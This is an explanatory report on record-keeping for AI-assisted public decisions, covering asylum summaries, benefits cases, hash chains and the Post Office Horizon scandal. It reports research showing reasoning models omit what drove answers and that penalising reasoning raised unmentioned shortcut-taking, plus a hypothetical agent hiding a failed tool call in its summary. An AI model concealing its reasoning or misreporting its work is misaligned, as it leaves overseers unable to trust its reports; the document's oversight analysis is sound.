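An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. Each use of that software, such as a request for pay data, is a *tool call*. For each call, the record should include what the agent requested, what came back and when, and what permission the agent had. Suppose an agent asks the tax authority for Pryce's May pay, receives an error message, and uses an old figure from the benefits database instead. Its summary might give a plausible amount without mentioning the failed request. A caseworker checking the summary could miss the problem, which would be obvious from the list of tool calls.

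Where a model drafts a letter or assessment, the agency should keep both the draft and the official's final version. Comparing them shows which words came from the model and what the official changed. Ojewale and colleagues also imagine a hospital where follow-up care is delayed after doctors start using a note-writing assistant. The investigators need to know how often the doctors accepted the assistant's text with minimal edits. These figures need careful interpretation because a doctor may leave a draft alone when it is correct and may rewrite one heavily for style.

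Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to record enough to tell whether a change in configuration could explain a change in results, but not every low-level setting. To protect privacy, their prototype can log a hash of each request and response, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. They suggest that the record then point to fuller logs kept under tighter access controls. An agency must keep those fuller logs, because nobody can recover a lost summary from its hash. The hash can only confirm that a summary someone produces is the original.

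### Why a rerun cannot replace the stored output

An agency that has kept the inputs and the right version of a conventional scoring model can usually run a case again and get the same score. Language models are less predictable. British government guidance from 2024, quoted in the legal opinion *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, described such a model as choosing words by probability from options it classes as plausible. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, commissioned the opinion in connection with its work on asylum.

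Small chances of variation add up over a long text. If a summary has 300 words and the model has a 99% chance of producing the same word as last time at each position, the chance of an identical summary is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Most of the differences would be harmless, such as "job" for "work", but one rerun might mention Pryce's irregular pay dates and another might omit them.

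Engineers can set the model to always pick the most likely word. This removes most of the variation, but tiny rounding differences between runs can still change which word is picked when two are almost equally likely. To reproduce an output, the agency would also need the same retrieved documents and the same model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

An agency can learn something about the tool's reliability from reruns, for example if staff run the same prompt a hundred times and the pay dates are missing from 20 of the summaries. But only a stored copy of the summary that Pryce's caseworker read can show whether the dates were missing from it.

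### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An agency could copy this text into the record as the explanation for a recommendation, but experiments show that it can leave out what led the model to its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had prompted it.

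Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

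Both results show that an agency cannot assume a factor played no part in a decision because it is absent from the model's reasoning. If a claimant's nationality does not appear in the reasoning, for example, the agency still has to test whether changing the nationality changes the output. The results do not give an error rate for benefits or asylum decisions, since the tasks were quite different.

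The reasoning text can still be worth keeping in the raw output, labelled as the model's, because a reviewer can check a statement such as "income doubled in May" against the pay data. But the text does not belong in the reasons field, which is for the official's own reasons.

### Tracing an error in an asylum summary

Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the official who decides a claim may not be the one who conducted the interview. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group.

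Technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot's decision-makers could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. About six of the 26 users who answered a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. The ministry found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the decision-makers in its test never saw the rejected summaries.

The tool later went into general use without that filter. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that specialists had checked about 0.3% of the summaries from April to July. The specialists sampled 203 summaries and failed 22% at a first assessment, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They examined 56 at a second stage and failed 30, about 15% of the sample.

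Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is rough because the ministry may have marked the two sets differently. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) examines the ministry's marking rules. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for such omissions alone, so the 22% may understate the problem. Illingworth also reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 of the 203 summaries unaccounted for.

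Even the date the tool came into use is unclear. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament dated 20 April, the minister Norris (2026) said that it had not yet been rolled out operationally. Open Rights Group says it was introduced for all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Both can be right if it was introduced in the last ten days of the month. But someone who received a refusal that April could not tell from public statements whether the tool had played any part, and would need an entry in their own file to show this.

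#### The dispute over whether officials read the transcript

In the legal opinion of March 2026, three barristers argue that the ministry's safeguards are inadequate. The summary has no references to the transcript, so an official cannot easily check it. Claimants do not learn that the ministry used AI and never see the summary, although they are best placed to notice a mistake. The barristers consider this secrecy likely to be unlawful. They call for technical measures that make officials view the source material, and for an audit trail of each step to verify that officials did not disregard it. The barristers wrote the opinion for a campaigning organisation, and a court might disagree.

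The Home Office maintains that the tool does not replace any part of the decision-making process. The barristers doubt this, because they find it hard to see how the tool could save time if officials still read the whole transcript carefully. But it could help them read faster by telling them what to look for, and some pilot users said that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them what the claim was about. A log of which transcript pages officials opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than either side now has.

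#### From the summary to the refusal

Suppose a man tells his interviewer, in answer 34, that police detained him in 2019 and again in 2022. His written statement also mentions both detentions, but the AI summary of the interview mentions only the first. The official refuses his claim partly because his accounts "differ". If the file contains only the transcript and the refusal letter, a lawyer can prove that the finding is wrong, but the error will look like one official's careless reading, and nobody will check other claims for the same fault.

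To trace the error, the ministry would need the transcript as the model received it, with numbered answers. It already keeps transcripts and recordings. It would also need the exact summary, the time the model produced it, the model version, the prompt and the settings. Open Rights Group reports that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the ministry has refused to disclose the prompt. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the instructions encouraged the model to leave out repeated events.

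Each sentence of the summary should link to the answers that support it. The pilot's designers left out such links to keep the tool simple. Links would quickly expose an invented detention, since no answer would support it, but not an omitted one, since the summary would have no sentence about it to check. To help catch omissions, the software could list the answers that no sentence of the summary draws on, which might make answer 34 stand out.

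The investigator should next establish what the official read. If the log shows that the official opened the summary but not the page with answer 34, the summary is the likely source of the mistake. If the official did open that page, the investigator should ask about it. The investigator should also check the drafts of the refusal letter. Each finding of fact in the letter should cite its evidence, so that the investigator can tell whether an error came from relying on the summary or from misreading the transcript.

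Finally, the investigator needs to know whether anyone had questioned this summary, and which other cases used the same prompt and model version. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Staff may have seen few errors, or they may have lacked the time or means to notice and report them.

The barristers also suggest a simpler tool that would index the transcript instead of rewriting it. For example, it might list answers 10, 34 and 56 under detention. An index can also miss a passage, but it points the official to the claimant's own words and leaves much less machine-written text to preserve and check.

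### How much to record

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) advises that, for many uses of AI, existing approvals such as signing off a document or closing a ticket are enough evidence of human review. Agencies need a separate review log only where they consider it appropriate. For repetitive work such as turning scanned pages into text, checking a sample may suffice.

There is a good case for this restraint. Staff who have to fill in a second form for every routine task will soon do it mechanically, and the forms will appear to show care when they don't. Recording everything can also hide what matters, expose private details and, as Cobbe and colleagues note, require vast storage.

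Oregon's worked example, however, is a low-risk internal task that affects nobody's rights, and the state requires more detailed review for higher-risk uses. A signature shows who approved a letter and when, but not whether an AI system drafted it or what the draft said. Existing approvals are enough only if staff also record that they used AI and keep any output that could matter later.

The burden of keeping records depends on whether software or caseworkers do the recording. If each of the housing agency's 10,000 monthly records takes up 200 kilobytes, the agency needs about two gigabytes of storage a month, which is trivial. If caseworkers spend an extra 30 seconds typing on each case, that adds about 83 hours of work a month. The agency should therefore let software capture whatever it can and ask caseworkers to type only where their reasoning matters.

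Canada's assessment already contains two questions that help to set the level: whether the agency can reverse the effects of a decision, and how long they may last. An agency could use the answers to scale its records like this:

| Stakes | Example | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on anyone's rights | AI summary of a staff meeting | The existing approval and a note of the tool and its version |
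| Money or services, with effects the agency can largely reverse | The cut to Pryce's housing benefit | Every field in her record, plus the full prompt, output and tool calls if the system uses a language model |
| Severe or lasting harm | Refusing asylum, or taking a child into care | All of that, plus every draft, a log of the evidence the official opened, and a source for each finding of fact |

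When judging the stakes, the agency should consider how many people the system affects as well as the size of each decision. An error of €5 a month looks trivial in one file, but across 10,000 households it comes to €50,000 a month.

The agency has to decide what to record for the whole system before any cases arrive. In early June, Pryce's file looked like thousands of others, and nobody knew she would challenge the result. The software should save the inputs, the output and the screen for every claimant, including those whose benefit stays the same. The agency can then ask for written reasons in fewer cases, such as cuts and overrides.

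## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

The housing agency can rely on these fields only if its software creates a record for every decision and nobody changes the entries afterwards. Missing records and altered records need different checks. Software can prove that Pryce's record has not changed since June, but that would not help a neighbour whose benefit the agency cut without creating a record.

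### Finding missing records

An agency has to look for gaps in its records, because nobody will come across a missing record by chance. Some organisations know about gaps and don't disclose them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to the cover-up of a software fault at HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts in England and Wales. The fault caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or made to appear lost.

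The main check is a *reconciliation*, in which the agency matches its decisions with its records one by one. The list of decisions must come from somewhere other than the record store. The housing agency can use its payment system, which needs a decision to continue, reduce or stop each award. Its figures for June might look like this:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Recommendations the AI system made | 10,000 |
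| Cases still undecided at the end of the month | 60 |
| Decisions in the payment system | 9,940 |
| Records in the record store | 9,912 |
| Duplicate records | 7 |
| Records of test claims, with no real decision | 3 |
| Decisions with a record | 9,902 |
| Decisions without a record | 38 |

Thirty-eight records are missing, but comparing only the totals, 9,940 and 9,912, would show a difference of 28, because the ten surplus records offset ten of the missing ones.

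The pattern of the gaps helps to explain them. If caseworkers made 31 of the 38 decisions with missing records between 14:10 and 14:50 on 17 June, the logging service probably failed that afternoon. The other seven need a closer look, especially if one caseworker made them all. Staff can rebuild some missing records from other systems, but should mark each one with the date they rebuilt it.

Software should test each record for missing fields. A caseworker can pass a simple test by typing a full stop as the reason, so the agency should also look for entries that are meaningless or repeated many times. The agency should store "none" differently from a blank, because a blank list of tool calls may mean that the system failed to capture them.

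A monthly check may find a logging fault weeks too late. An empty log may mean that nobody made a decision or that logging failed. To tell the difference, the system can write a test entry every minute and alert staff when one fails to arrive. The agency should settle in advance whether caseworkers may keep making decisions while logging is down. It could block decisions to cut payments, which can wait an hour, but allow decisions to continue payments and record them afterwards, so that no claimant goes without money because of a broken log.

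Reconciliation misses anything that neither system counted. If a caseworker persuades someone by phone to withdraw a claim, or pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot that the agency doesn't know about, the totals will still match. To find these cases, the agency has to talk to staff and read claimants' complaints.

### Detecting altered records

*Append-only* storage allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones, including deletion. This stops ordinary users from altering the record of a decision, but the storage's administrators may be able to switch off the restriction or replace the whole file.

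A *hash chain* can expose such a change. Altering one character of a text gives it a completely different hash, and with a modern hashing method nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. The software computes each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash. Real hashes often have 64 characters, but the examples below are invented and shorter.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
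|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 June: system recommends reducing award to €180 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9 June: caseworker 218 sets award at €180 | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | 10 June: agency posts letter to claimant | b09a | 42d5 |

Suppose an administrator changes entry 1 to "system recommends continuing award at €420" to shift the blame to the caseworker. The hash of entry 1 is now e3f8, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. The administrator can put e3f8 into entry 2, but that changes entry 2's hash to 1d60, which no longer matches entry 3. Putting 1d60 into entry 3 makes the forged chain consistent and changes the final hash to 9a27.

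The forgery shows only in the last hash, which is 9a27 instead of 42d5, and only someone who kept a copy of 42d5 can notice. The agency should therefore send its latest hash every night to someone outside its control, such as the national auditor, who can't read Pryce's details from it. The outside copy also reveals whether anyone has deleted entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but consistent chain. An administrator could still rewrite or delete entries made since the last hash was sent, so sending hashes more often gives better protection.

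A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. The caseworker's reason, "Her income has doubled", was false on 9 June, and the chain would preserve it unchanged. Privacy law may later require the agency to delete personal details, so the agency should keep those details outside the chain and put only their hashes in it.

To check one entry against the outside copy, the checker also needs every later entry, including those about other claimants. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the agency makes four records in a day and Pryce's is the second. The software hashes each record, combines the first two hashes into one and the last two into another, then combines those two into a single hash, the *root*, which goes to the auditor. To prove that Pryce's record is unchanged, the agency gives her lawyer the record, the hash of the first record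 and the combined hash of the last two. The lawyer can recompute the root and compare it with the auditor's copy without seeing anyone else's file. With 10,000 records, the lawyer would need only 14 hashes. Each record should contain a long random number, so that nobody can guess the details in another person's record and test the guess against its hash.

### When the vendor holds the logs

A vendor that runs a system often stores its logs too, which may include the evidence of its own mistakes. The agency should negotiate these terms before it signs:

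- The agency owns the logs and receives a copy every day, in a format it can read without the vendor's software.
- It can export everything at any time without a charge for each request, including after the contract ends or if the vendor goes bankrupt.
- The vendor suspends routine deletion when a dispute begins, and admits auditors.
- The vendor reports any fault that could affect the records, and any access its own staff have had to them.

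An export right is of little use if nobody has tested it, so once a year the agency should pick a few old decisions and check whether its staff can reconstruct them from the exported files.

The people who run the system should not be able to edit its records, whether they work for the vendor or the agency. An engineer who controls both the model and its log can hide a bad update. Emergency access to the record store should require two people and leave an entry in a log that neither can change. An agency too small to assign these duties to different people can ask an archive or another public body to hold a second copy.

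### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for Britain's Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. It was conventional software rather than AI. Subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to cover the shortfalls it showed. Many insisted no money was missing, but the Post Office prosecuted them and courts wrongly convicted hundreds.

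Fujitsu kept an audit store of branch transactions that was more detailed than the reports the Post Office normally used. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, examined a disputed reversal of a customer's payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The usual report attributed the reversal to the subpostmaster, but Horizon had made it automatically after a connection failed. Rose could see this in Fujitsu's logs, though she doubted she would have recognised it if she hadn't already discussed the problem. The same kind of data could have helped other subpostmasters show that they had not made a transaction. But the Post Office's contract allowed only a limited number of free requests for the data each year, and Post Office prosecutors often did not obtain it.

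In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, edit or delete branch data in the Post Office's Horizon system without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if someone had made it at the branch counter. Until July 2015, the logs of Fujitsu's most powerful accounts showed when staff logged on and off but not what they did. A hash chain would have preserved a false insertion just as it would a real sale. Investigators also needed a full record of what Fujitsu's staff did, kept where those staff could not edit it.

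The Post Office also withheld evidence it had. In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke, whose firm prosecuted for the Post Office, advised that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known about bugs and not told the courts. Weeks later he wrote again, after hearing of an instruction to shred minutes of calls about Horizon's faults. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made those prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court.

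Some subpostmasters used an earlier program, Capture. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, who campaigns for them, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had at first said it had no information on Capture, so campaigners had pieced together how it worked from people who came forward (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By then the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

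#### The presumption that computers work correctly

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). If Pryce lived there and her agency prosecuted her for hiding income, she would need evidence that the system had misread her wages. The agency and its vendor would hold most of that evidence. Subpostmasters were in that position, and Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how anyone could contest a faulty system without proper access to it.

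Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section without replacing it. In January 2025 the ministry opened a call for evidence on the presumption that computer evidence is correct. According to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the ministry warned that trials could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. It also said that a new rule would not stop a party from misleading a court. New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) reports the ministry's view that the Horizon injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence.

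The ministry has a point, since the Post Office could have obtained Fujitsu's data under the existing law. But prosecutors would have had a stronger reason to ask for it if they had been required to show that Horizon was reliable. The rule also need not treat a text message like a complex accounting system. The ministry itself raised a distinction between ordinary digital evidence and software-generated evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three tiers of legal scrutiny, ranging from probabilistic AI to rule-based devices, and a shift in the burden of proof.

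Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would have abolished the presumption. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. In support, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He had the impression from a meeting that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, according to Parallel Parliament.

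That route may allow only limited change. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. In discussing expert witnesses, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the rules could require prosecutors to disclose more about a system but could not abolish the presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made later that month, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. The presumption was therefore still in place at the end of June 2026. In the United States, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held back a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for further study in May 2026, according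 to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

### Recording who opened a file

People can misuse a file without changing it. An employee of the housing agency might look up Pryce because she is a neighbour or a former partner, and a log of decisions would not record the lookup.

Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police and other criminal justice bodies, requires automated systems to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must be enough to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received it. The directive does not cover ordinary benefits decisions, but a benefits agency has the same reasons to keep such a log.

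Britain copied these requirements into section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018, but has since dropped the requirement to log a justification for consulting or disclosing data. Section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, deletes the words "justification for, and" from the rules on both. The change took effect in August 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Enhanced DUAA implementation tracker*. Police must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, the people involved.

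Supporters of the change argue that software can record a time and a username automatically, while an officer has to type a justification. The government estimated that the change would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year. It also argued that someone who looks up a former partner is unlikely to record the real reason.

Even a false reason can be useful. If an officer types "burglary enquiry" but has no burglary case, an auditor can check the entry against the officer's cases. Having to give a reason may also deter people from browsing out of curiosity. If no reason was recorded, an investigator has to ask officers months later why they opened a file, and even honest officers may not remember.

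An agency can keep much of this benefit with little typing. When Pryce's caseworker opened her file on 9 June from a list of assigned cases, the software could have recorded that assignment as the reason. It would require a typed reason only when someone searched for her by name without an assigned task, and a supervisor could review those searches each week.

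## Recording overrides and disagreements

A log of who opened a file can show that a caseworker looked at Pryce's pay dates, but not whether the dates changed the caseworker's mind. To learn that, the agency has to record when officials depart from the system's recommendations, and why. The design of this record can also influence the decisions, because busy caseworkers may avoid whichever option takes more work.

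### Which departures count

A form with only two buttons, "accept" and "reject", hides many departures. Suppose the system recommends cutting a claimant's benefit from €420 to €180. Instead of accepting, the caseworker might do any of the following:

| What the caseworker does | Type | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the benefit at €420 | Full override | The new outcome and the reason |
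| Cuts it to €300 | Partial override | Both amounts and the reason |
| Asks for a payslip before deciding | Deferral | What is missing, with a link to the eventual decision |
| Passes the case to a specialist | Escalation | Who received it and why, with a link to their decision |
| Corrects a pay figure and runs the system again | Corrected input | Both recommendations; an override of the original one if the outcome differs |
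| Rewrites a letter that the system drafted | Edited draft | Both versions; an override only if a finding, reason or outcome changed |

Deferrals and corrected inputs are easy to lose. If the payslip arrives and the caseworker leaves the benefit at €420, the final decision is an override, but a form that closed when the caseworker deferred the decision won't show it. A caseworker who corrects a figure and reruns the system will usually accept the new recommendation. If the software keeps only the latest recommendation, the file will show an acceptance but not the error the caseworker caught.

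The definition of an override also affects the reported rate. If caseworkers make 300 full and 200 partial overrides in a month with 10,000 decisions, an agency that counts both will report 5%, while one that counts only full overrides will report 3%. Agencies should therefore publish their definition with the figure.

Some software limits the decisions a reviewer can record. Britain's Home Office has a tool that recommends whether a migrant on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracking device. Reviewers can only accept or reject its recommendation, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, a summary of the charity's complaint about this and another tool. A reviewer who favours a different arrangement therefore cannot record it as a decision.

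Scores cause a different problem, because a score is not a recommendation. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of child-protection caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate each one. Some randomly chosen teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The risk was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

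The teams had to choose between investigating a report and closing it, and scores in the middle were little help. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said about a score of 12. If the team then closed the report, nobody could say whether it had overridden the tool. An agency that uses scores should decide before launch which ones count as a recommendation to act, which as a recommendation not to act, and which as neither.

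### Whether to record a provisional view first

People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they see, an effect called *anchoring*. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), discusses this effect in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). One remedy is for officials to decide some cases before they see the system's output, so that the agency can compare their decisions with that output.

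Douglas County used a version of this. Its teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached an assessment before opening the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided against a new investigation into alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing the score of 20, a caseworker was no longer comfortable with that decision. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a joint investigation. A file with only the score and the final decision would make it look as if the team had agreed with the tool from the start.

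Committing to a view early may also lead officials to ignore information that a tool has and they lack. When a score differed from their assessment, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering, and the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions. The transcripts show how caseworkers treated the scores but not who was right, so they can't establish whether caseworkers ignored useful information.

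For Pryce's agency, the main obstacle is time. If each provisional view takes two minutes, recording one for all 10,000 cases would take about 333 hours a month, while a random sample of 500 would take about 17 hours. The software should hide the recommendation until the caseworker saves the provisional view, and should then lock that entry. In child protection, where the Douglas County teams already spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, the agency has time to record a provisional view for every report.

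### Reason codes, free text or both

A form should normally have a code for the main reason and one sentence naming the fact that decided the matter and where the official found it. The agency can count the codes to find patterns without reading every record, while the sentence explains the individual case in detail that a code can't provide. A checker can also use the sentence to spot a wrong code, which might have helped the New Zealand ministry whose staff recorded refusals of food grants under the wrong code.

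The codes should reflect what officials object to. Eiermann and colleagues sorted the objections in Douglas County into three groups: the score relied too much on history, it gave too much or too little weight to particular risk factors, or it missed the context. These groups are too broad for a developer to know what to fix, but the examples behind them suggest narrower codes. Codes 1 to 7 below come from the transcripts, and the rest are additions for a benefits agency.

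| Code | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old events count too much | A team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns |
| 2 | A recent event is missing | A divorce may have triggered a parent's drinking |
| 3 | One factor has the wrong weight | Caseworkers blamed a high score on alcohol, although the parents had been sober for two weeks |
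| 4 | Wrong person or household | The score appeared to reflect allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight |
| 5 | Help is already in place | Social workers were already in contact with the family |
| 6 | The source is doubtful | The allegation came from an adult in the middle of a divorce |
| 7 | The output is unclear | The score was in the middle of the scale |
| 8 | An input is wrong, missing or out of date | A misplaced comma made a payment look suspiciously large |
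| 9 | The rule does not fit the law or the case | The system counted late wages as this month's income |
| 10 | The law allows discretion | The claimant would lose their home |
| 11 | Other | The caseworker must explain in the text |

An official's reason for overriding a score can rest on a false belief about the tool. Caseworkers in Douglas County expected high scores for parents with criminal records, but the tool did not use those records. The override form should have one field for the deciding fact in the case and another for any suspected fault in the tool. Developers can investigate the suspected fault, while an appeal body will mostly need the deciding fact.

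The software, not the caseworker, should record when a case has no recommendation. In Douglas County, reports that arrived after 5 p.m. had no score, and some teams guessed what it would have been. If caseworkers had to choose a code for such cases, the agency might count a missing score as a disagreement with the tool.

Before launch, two people should separately assign codes to the same 50 written reasons. If they often choose different codes, the agency needs to merge or redefine them.

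### Whether acceptances also need reasons

Many agencies would naturally ask for reasons only when an official departs from the system, as the Home Office did with Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). This tool recommends which immigration case staff should take up next and what action to consider. The ministry says that IPIC applies written "business rules", which include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions, and that it was not trained on data. Managers can narrow the list of cases, which the tool returns in order of priority. According to Privacy International, its recommendations inform decisions on matters including detention, removal, voluntary departure and denial of services.

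The Home Office released redacted manuals and training guides after freedom of information requests and a complaint to the ICO. Drawing on these documents, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The charity asks what would stop officials with heavy backlogs from accepting recommendations because it is less work.

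The Home Office's answer appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which ruled on one of the information requests. The ministry said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system. The ministry also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. The ICO accepted the explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was ruling on what the ministry had to disclose, not on whether the ministry's use of IPIC complied with data protection law.

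On 18 August 2025, Privacy International raised that second issue in a complaint to the ICO about both IPIC and the tagging tool. It argued that human review was inadequate and that some decisions might in effect be solely automated. It wanted the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with the tools, or at least to bring them into line with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome at the end of May 2026. In October, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still included IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was trialling or using.

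The two sides also disagree about the tool's scope. The ministry says that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions and cases under the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. The tool's scope affects how much harm a careless acceptance could do, but the form is imbalanced either way.

#### How unequal effort distorts decisions and data

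Suppose Pryce's agency copied IPIC's design, so that accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes three minutes of typing. Of the 10,000 recommendations in a month, 1,000 are wrong, and caseworkers have doubts about 600 of those. If the extra work deters them from rejecting a quarter of the 600, they reject 450 and accept 150. Together with the 400 errors that nobody noticed, 550 wrong recommendations are recorded as accepted.

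These numbers are invented, and the disclosed manuals cannot show how often IPIC's users gave in. But the example shows that the damage goes beyond the 150 claimants. The agency would see 450 overrides instead of 600, and a developer who treated every acceptance as a correct answer would train the next model on 550 errors. The record would also overrepresent simple errors, because caseworkers can explain a wrong name in five words, while a doubt about someone's fitness to travel may take a paragraph.

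The unequal time limits also favor acceptance. If officials could change a rejection for five days but an acceptance for only one, an official who had second thoughts on the third day could turn a rejection into an acceptance, but not the reverse.

There is a case for requiring more explanation from officials who depart from a recommendation than from those who accept it. A duty to explain helps managers detect favouritism or prejudice, and it may keep officials from deciding similar cases differently. The Home Office might add that an accepted recommendation needs a further step before it takes effect, but that step protects people only if staff reconsider the case when they take it. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm represents people affected by IPIC, said in a statement published by Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. A lawyer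 who wants to challenge such an acceptance has no reasoning to examine.

The UK regulator's guidance can support either design. The ICO's *Human review* toolkit page calls for a log of overrides with reasons, much as Canada's 2024 draft directive did. Further down, it also calls for a log of reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them. An agency that followed only the first passage would have the same imbalance as IPIC.

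The agency can ask for reasons based on how a decision affects the claimant, whether or not the decision follows the system. If 1,200 of the month's decisions cut or stop a payment and each reason takes 30 seconds, recording the reasons takes ten hours. For a cut based on earnings, the caseworker could select the payments that justify it from a dated list. Pryce's caseworker would then have had to select the payments dated 2 May and 30 May. This would have put both dates on the screen, though it would not have guaranteed a better decision.

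### Whether supervisors must approve overrides

Supervisor approval can catch a mistaken override before it takes effect. It can also alert a manager to a faulty rule when several caseworkers raise the same objection. But if overrides need approval and acceptances don't, the agency again makes it harder to disagree than to agree.

Fear of scrutiny can discourage overrides even when they need no formal approval, as happened in Poland's employment offices. From 2014 to 2019, the offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on details such as age, education and work history. The profile determined how much support each person received. Advisers could change it, but the AP reports that they rarely did, for fear of being punished for errors. Their handbook included a warning that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool told staff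 in the pilot not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

The EDPS lists further causes. Advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared questions from higher authorities. With so many causes, the number of changes does not show how much the record itself deterred people. But the trainer's warning shows that staff may see an override log as a threat if nobody tells them what it is for.

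In Douglas County, one team worried that "because of the score" a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report. When a supervisor sees the same output as the caseworker, both may defer to it.

Pryce's agency could tie approval to the size of the effect instead. A cut above the caseworker's €300 limit would need a supervisor's approval whether or not the system recommended it, but an override that keeps a payment going would not. Supervisors could later check a sample containing equal numbers of acceptances and overrides.

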